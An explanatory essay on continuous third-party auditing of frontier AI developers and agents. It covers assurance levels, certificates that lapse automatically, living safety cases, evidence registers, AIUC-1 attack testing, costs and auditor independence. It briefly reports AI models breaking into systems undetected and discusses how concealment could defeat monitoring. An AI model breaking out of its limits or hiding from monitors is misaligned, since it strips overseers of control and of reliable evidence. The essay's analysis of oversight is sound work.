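An assessor who has spent three weeks at a company should express less confidence than one who has spent three years there. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that difference in confidence clear.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What she still takes on trust | Feasible, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
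| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal information | Most of what the company tells her | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Internal documents, decision records, interviews, some monitoring | That her samples are typical and nobody is deceiving her | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision; extensive monitoring | That the monitoring itself works | Perhaps early 2027 |
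| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Very little | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

The operating record matters much more from the second level up. At the first level, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, she might confirm that staff followed the release procedure for a particular launch.

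Early pilots had reached the first level by January 2026. METR's later review of Anthropic's automated research had several features of the second level but covered only one kind of risk. The METR evaluators now embedded at Anthropic have some, but not all, of the access that the third level requires.

A new developer would need years to reach the third level, however good its procedures were. A strong conclusion would still require a long operating history, but an assessor would observe the company while it built that history.

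### How a live certificate would lapse

A live certificate would be valid only while its stated conditions held, unlike a three-year ISO certificate. Brundage and colleagues suggest conditions such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. The company would warn the auditor of planned changes, and monitoring would check for any others. If a condition failed, the certificate would carry a warning or drop to a lower level until the auditor had completed a review. A public website could show each company's current status.

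Brundage and colleagues also warn auditors against overreacting, which a badly designed condition could easily make them do. Suppose the certificate requires a filter to stop 99% of attacks, and software tests it with 1,000 randomly chosen attacks every day. If the filter really stops 99.3%, seven attacks will get through on an average day, but more than ten will get through on about one day in ten. If the certificate lapsed after each of those days, it would lapse about 36 times a year even though the filter met the requirement.

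A better rule would be to run another 10,000 attacks immediately after a failed daily test, and suspend the finding only if more than 100 got through. The same filter would fail that retest less than one time in a thousand. If the filter got worse and stopped only 98% of attacks, it would fail the daily test on about 99% of days and would almost certainly fail the retest too.

Organisations certified in information security already have to maintain their controls continuously, and an aviation company must seek an amendment to its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. No frontier developer appears to hold a certificate that lapses automatically.

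### Keeping a safety case current

Writing the conditions requires knowing what the conclusion depends on. Developers can work this out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers can mostly leave a finished safety case unchanged until the design changes or certification comes up again. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so Lee and colleagues want the case to change with the system. They would link safety claims to live measurements, and one of their four reusable patterns is for systems that keep evolving.

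For a chatbot with a filter against biological misuse, the work might go like this:

1. The developer states its main claim, that the chatbot gives novices no serious help in making a biological weapon. It splits this into smaller claims that it can measure, such as that the filter stops dangerous requests.
2. It chooses an indicator for each claim. For the filter, this could be the share of dangerous test requests that get through.
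3. It sets limits before it sees any results. Above 1%, staff must review the claim, and above 2% they must withdraw the version.
4. It runs the same tests on each new version and on the last version the assessor examined. If the share has risen from 0.4% to 0.8%, the result is still within the limit, but it has doubled and somebody should find out why.
5. It updates the case, marks any claim that has lost its support, and sends the result to the assessor. It also keeps the old versions, so that she can see what the company believed at each release.

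Lee and colleagues describe three tools that could automate much of this. A "builder" would import test results and revise the case, a "validator" would help a government body or accredited outsider check it, and a "registry" would store the approved versions. They illustrate the approach with a government system for evaluating tenders, which is very different from a frontier model. The three tools together are still a proposal.

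A company may build its product on another company's model, which can change without notice. Such a company should run safety tests on fixed dates as well as before its own releases.

Automatic updates could keep a safety case's indicators current after its argument has failed. If the risk is considered low mainly because a model's abilities are limited, as METR judged for Anthropic's July 2026 models, a far more capable successor could remove that reason while every indicator for the safeguards stayed the same. The safety case therefore also needs indicators for its assumptions, including tests of the model's dangerous abilities without the filter.

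### An expiry date for each piece of evidence

A developer that changes one component has to know which evidence the change affects. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes an "Evidence Validity Register" for this purpose. Each entry records a claim, the test that supports it, and the exact model, prompts, tools and settings tested. It also lists an owner, a review date and how heavily the evidence depends on each component. The table shows the default response to a change.

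| Evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To some extent | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Only slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

Srivastava applies this to an imaginary customer service agent that can issue refunds. A major change to its model invalidates the evidence that the agent cannot exceed the refund limit. Staff can keep the results of a drill that timed how long they took to detect a problem, because the drill did not depend on the model.

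Evidence that needs a retest can support the existing authorisation until a deadline, but it cannot support giving the agent more power. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supports goes back to "unresolved", and the person who authorised the system has to review the authorisation. An authorisation cannot outlast the fixed expiry date of any evidence it depends on. For the highest-priority risks, Srivastava suggests daily automated checks, weekly human review, monthly retests of controls and authorisations of at most 90 days.

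The register would save a frontier developer little work on its models, because each new model would invalidate most of the evidence about behaviour. It would save more work on organisational evidence, and more for companies that keep the same model while changing the tools around it. Because the developer writes the entries and could mark an inconvenient dependency as slight, the assessor should check a sample of them.

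A long series of patches could also escape scrutiny. Srivastava acknowledges that the register does not model their combined effect and leaves each organisation to set its own cumulative limit. The paper's test results are invented for illustration, and nobody has shown that a company could maintain such a register at scale.

### AIUC-1 and its pairing with SOC 2

Companies can already buy a simpler form of continuous assessment for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. An AIUC-1 certificate covers an agent or group of agents, not the whole organisation.

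Under the arrangement Schellman (2026) announced, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman gathers the audit evidence and writes detailed reports. The tests include thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents. Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm that sells the audits, says auditors also examine the deployed agent's code, settings and logs.

The quarterly part covers the agent's behaviour. Auditors review the company's operational controls only once a year, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a support service on Amazon's online marketplace. BSI also sells the audit of operational controls.

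Certification typically takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), an article from Schellman. That is too short for a six-month observation period, so a customer must at first rely mainly on the tests and on the state of the controls when they were assessed. Later retests add a record of behaviour.

Quarterly tests can still miss some versions of an agent. If a company releases six versions in a year and AIUC tests whichever one is current each quarter, at least two versions will go untested. The standard is also reviewed every quarter (Mindgard, *AIUC-1 Explained*, 2026), so results from spring and autumn may not be comparable unless AIUC keeps some of the tests the same.

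Outsiders have little evidence of how well certified agents perform. UiPath, an automation company, put its agents through more than 2,000 technical evaluations, according to BriefGlance's *UiPath Sets AI Security Bar with First-of-its-Kind Agent Certification*, but that figure doesn't show how many the agents passed. No quarterly retest results appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether agents improve between tests or how often companies lose their certificates because of bad results. The Cloud Security Alliance nevertheless lets certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry, and cites the quarterly attack tests as part of what the mark means.

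AIUC and the AICPA, which sets the standards for SOC 2 reports, announced a joint certification on 19 October 2026. According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

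Combining SOC 2 with AIUC's standard makes sense if the SOC 2 report is Type 2. The accountant could say whether the company's security controls had worked over several months, and AIUC could say how the agent behaves now. A frontier developer would need more, because neither standard was designed for deciding whether a company should release a model with dangerous new abilities.

### A year with six releases

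Suppose a new developer starts working under its procedures on 1 February 2027 and releases a model about every two months. An assessor starts on the same day and issues a limited certificate with the first release. Her assessment combines daily monitoring, release reviews, quarterly attack tests and two governance reviews.

| Date | What the assessor checks | Finding that would suspend the certificate |
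|---|---|---|
| Every day, by software | Version in use, settings, filter, gaps in the logs | The public is using an untested version, or the filter has failed its retest |
| 1–26 February | Procedures, logging, first tests of the model | No certificate yet |
| 15 March, release 1 | Sign-off and tests of the final version | Launch before the tests finish |
| 3–7 May | Attack tests and a withdrawal drill | Staff cannot withdraw the model |
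| 17 May, release 2, retrained | Results compared with release 1 | Launch with a result over its limit |
| 12 July, release 3, adds web search | Misuse tests of the whole system before launch | Launch without her review |
| 2–13 August | Governance, attack tests, drill | Managers hid a safety objection from the board |
| 13 September, release 4, retrained | Results compared with release 3 | Launch with a result over its limit |
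| 1–5 November | Attack tests and a drill | A severe weakness that the company leaves open |
| 8 November, release 5, a cheaper version | Whether the safeguards still work on the smaller model | Launch with weaker safeguards and no review |
| 10 January 2028, release 6, much more capable | Dangerous abilities, and whether the old safety argument still holds | Launch while the main safety claim is unresolved |
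| 17–28 January | Governance, attack tests, drill | A remedy from August is unfinished without good reason |

Most suspensions would affect only part of the certificate. Suppose a daily check finds that engineers have moved a tenth of users to a faster, untested version. The findings on misuse lapse that afternoon because nobody knows whether the filter works with it. The developer moves the users back within two hours, and the assessor restores the findings the next day.

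The assessor would still need to know how the untested version was released. If engineers bypassed the sign-off rule, her finding on the release procedure should stay suspended until the company has fixed the flaw that let them do so and she has tried to bypass the rule herself. If managers hid a safety objection from the board, that would justify suspending the whole certificate, because she relies on the same managers for much of her other evidence.

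By the end of January she would have 365 daily checks but only four drills and six release decisions. Even if staff signed every release properly, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate would be 39%, the same as for an assessor who only read the files at the end of the year. Continuous assessment would not give her more drills or releases to examine, but she could question the people involved in each release while they still remembered it, and the developer could correct a fault found in March before it launched five more models.

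### Cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at the first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The second level might cost $1 million or more, and the third and fourth might each cost several million dollars a year. A $4 million bill would be 0.8% of revenue for a developer that only just meets Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold. For a start-up with revenue of $5 million, a $300,000 audit would be 6% of revenue.

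Proponents reply that the level should depend on the risk, so a company with a weak model does not need the most expensive level. Automation could also lower the price, and a register like Srivastava's would let staff repeat only the tests that a change affects. Brundage and colleagues admit that auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise. The objection is therefore fairly weak for the largest developers but serious for a small company with a dangerous model. Such a company might need a subsidy or a shared testing service.

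### Reliance on the developer's data

A live feed can be no better than the systems that supply it. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed the January incident, so an outside monitor connected to that search would have missed it too.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors at the second level to use statistical patterns in a model's answers to check that the version they tested is the one the public gets. The assessor could do part of this with just an ordinary customer account. Auditors could also take random samples of logs and compare the company's use of computing power with the training runs it has declared. Employees would have a protected way to report omissions, perhaps with a reward. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would assume the worst.

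These checks make concealment harder, but an auditor at the second level still assumes nobody is actively deceiving her. Ruling out deception requires the hardware checks of the fourth level, which Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible in January. Tools that let auditors test a model without either side exposing its secrets are also at an early stage. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have helped test one, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

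### Closeness between auditor and client

An assessor who works with the same people all year may become reluctant to suspend their certificate. AIUC-1 has a more formal version of this problem because AIUC publishes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and offers insurance for agents. Sigman writes that AIUC also helps clients find and fix gaps before certification, whereas the rules for ISO certifiers keep them out of their clients' internal audits.

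Customers and auditors overlap too. KPMG has had one of its AI products certified and has joined the consortium behind the standard. Fieldguide (2026), whose software supports AIUC-1 audits, also holds a certificate. Its announcement quotes Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, praising the rigour of the testing. Desai has questioned the objectivity of firms that examine controls they helped to design. These ties make the missing test results more important, though they don't show that any certificate was undeserved.

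The insurance could benefit the public, because AIUC or its partners would have a reason to test certified agents properly if they had to pay for the losses those agents caused. That incentive would be weaker for harms the policy excluded or a disaster too large for any insurer to cover.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a client and require a gap before people move between the auditing firm and the client. At the third level, someone other than the client would have to pay for the audit. They also want an oversight body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Two of the paper's co-authors work for AIUC and others for evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, so some of them have an interest in the growth of auditing, though not obviously in stricter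 rules for auditors.

Limits on income from one client would be harder to apply. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees can count as a threat to independence. A specialist firm with five equally large frontier clients would get 20% of its fees from each. Until there is another source of payment, a developer could at least have a second firm that took no part in the year's work re-examine a few of the assessor's decisions, including one not to suspend the certificate.

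### A shortage of qualified staff

Sensiba says only a few firms can assess agents under AIUC-1. It received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026 and full accreditation by November, after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a customer service company. An established accounting firm can apparently learn this work within months. Assessing frontier models takes rarer skills, and many of the people who have them own shares in the companies they would be auditing.

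Brundage and colleagues reply that no single firm needs every skill. A lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole assessment and hire specialists in biology, security or governance. A recent employee of the developer might do a narrow technical task if the conflict is disclosed, but could not lead the audit. Accounting firms and evaluation laboratories could work together in the same way.

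Software can do many repetitive checks, but an AI monitor built on the developer's own model may share that model's faults. People would still have to decide what an unusual result means. If only a few specialists can judge a test for biological-weapons assistance, they should spend their time on releases with results close to a limit and leave the daily filter tests to software.
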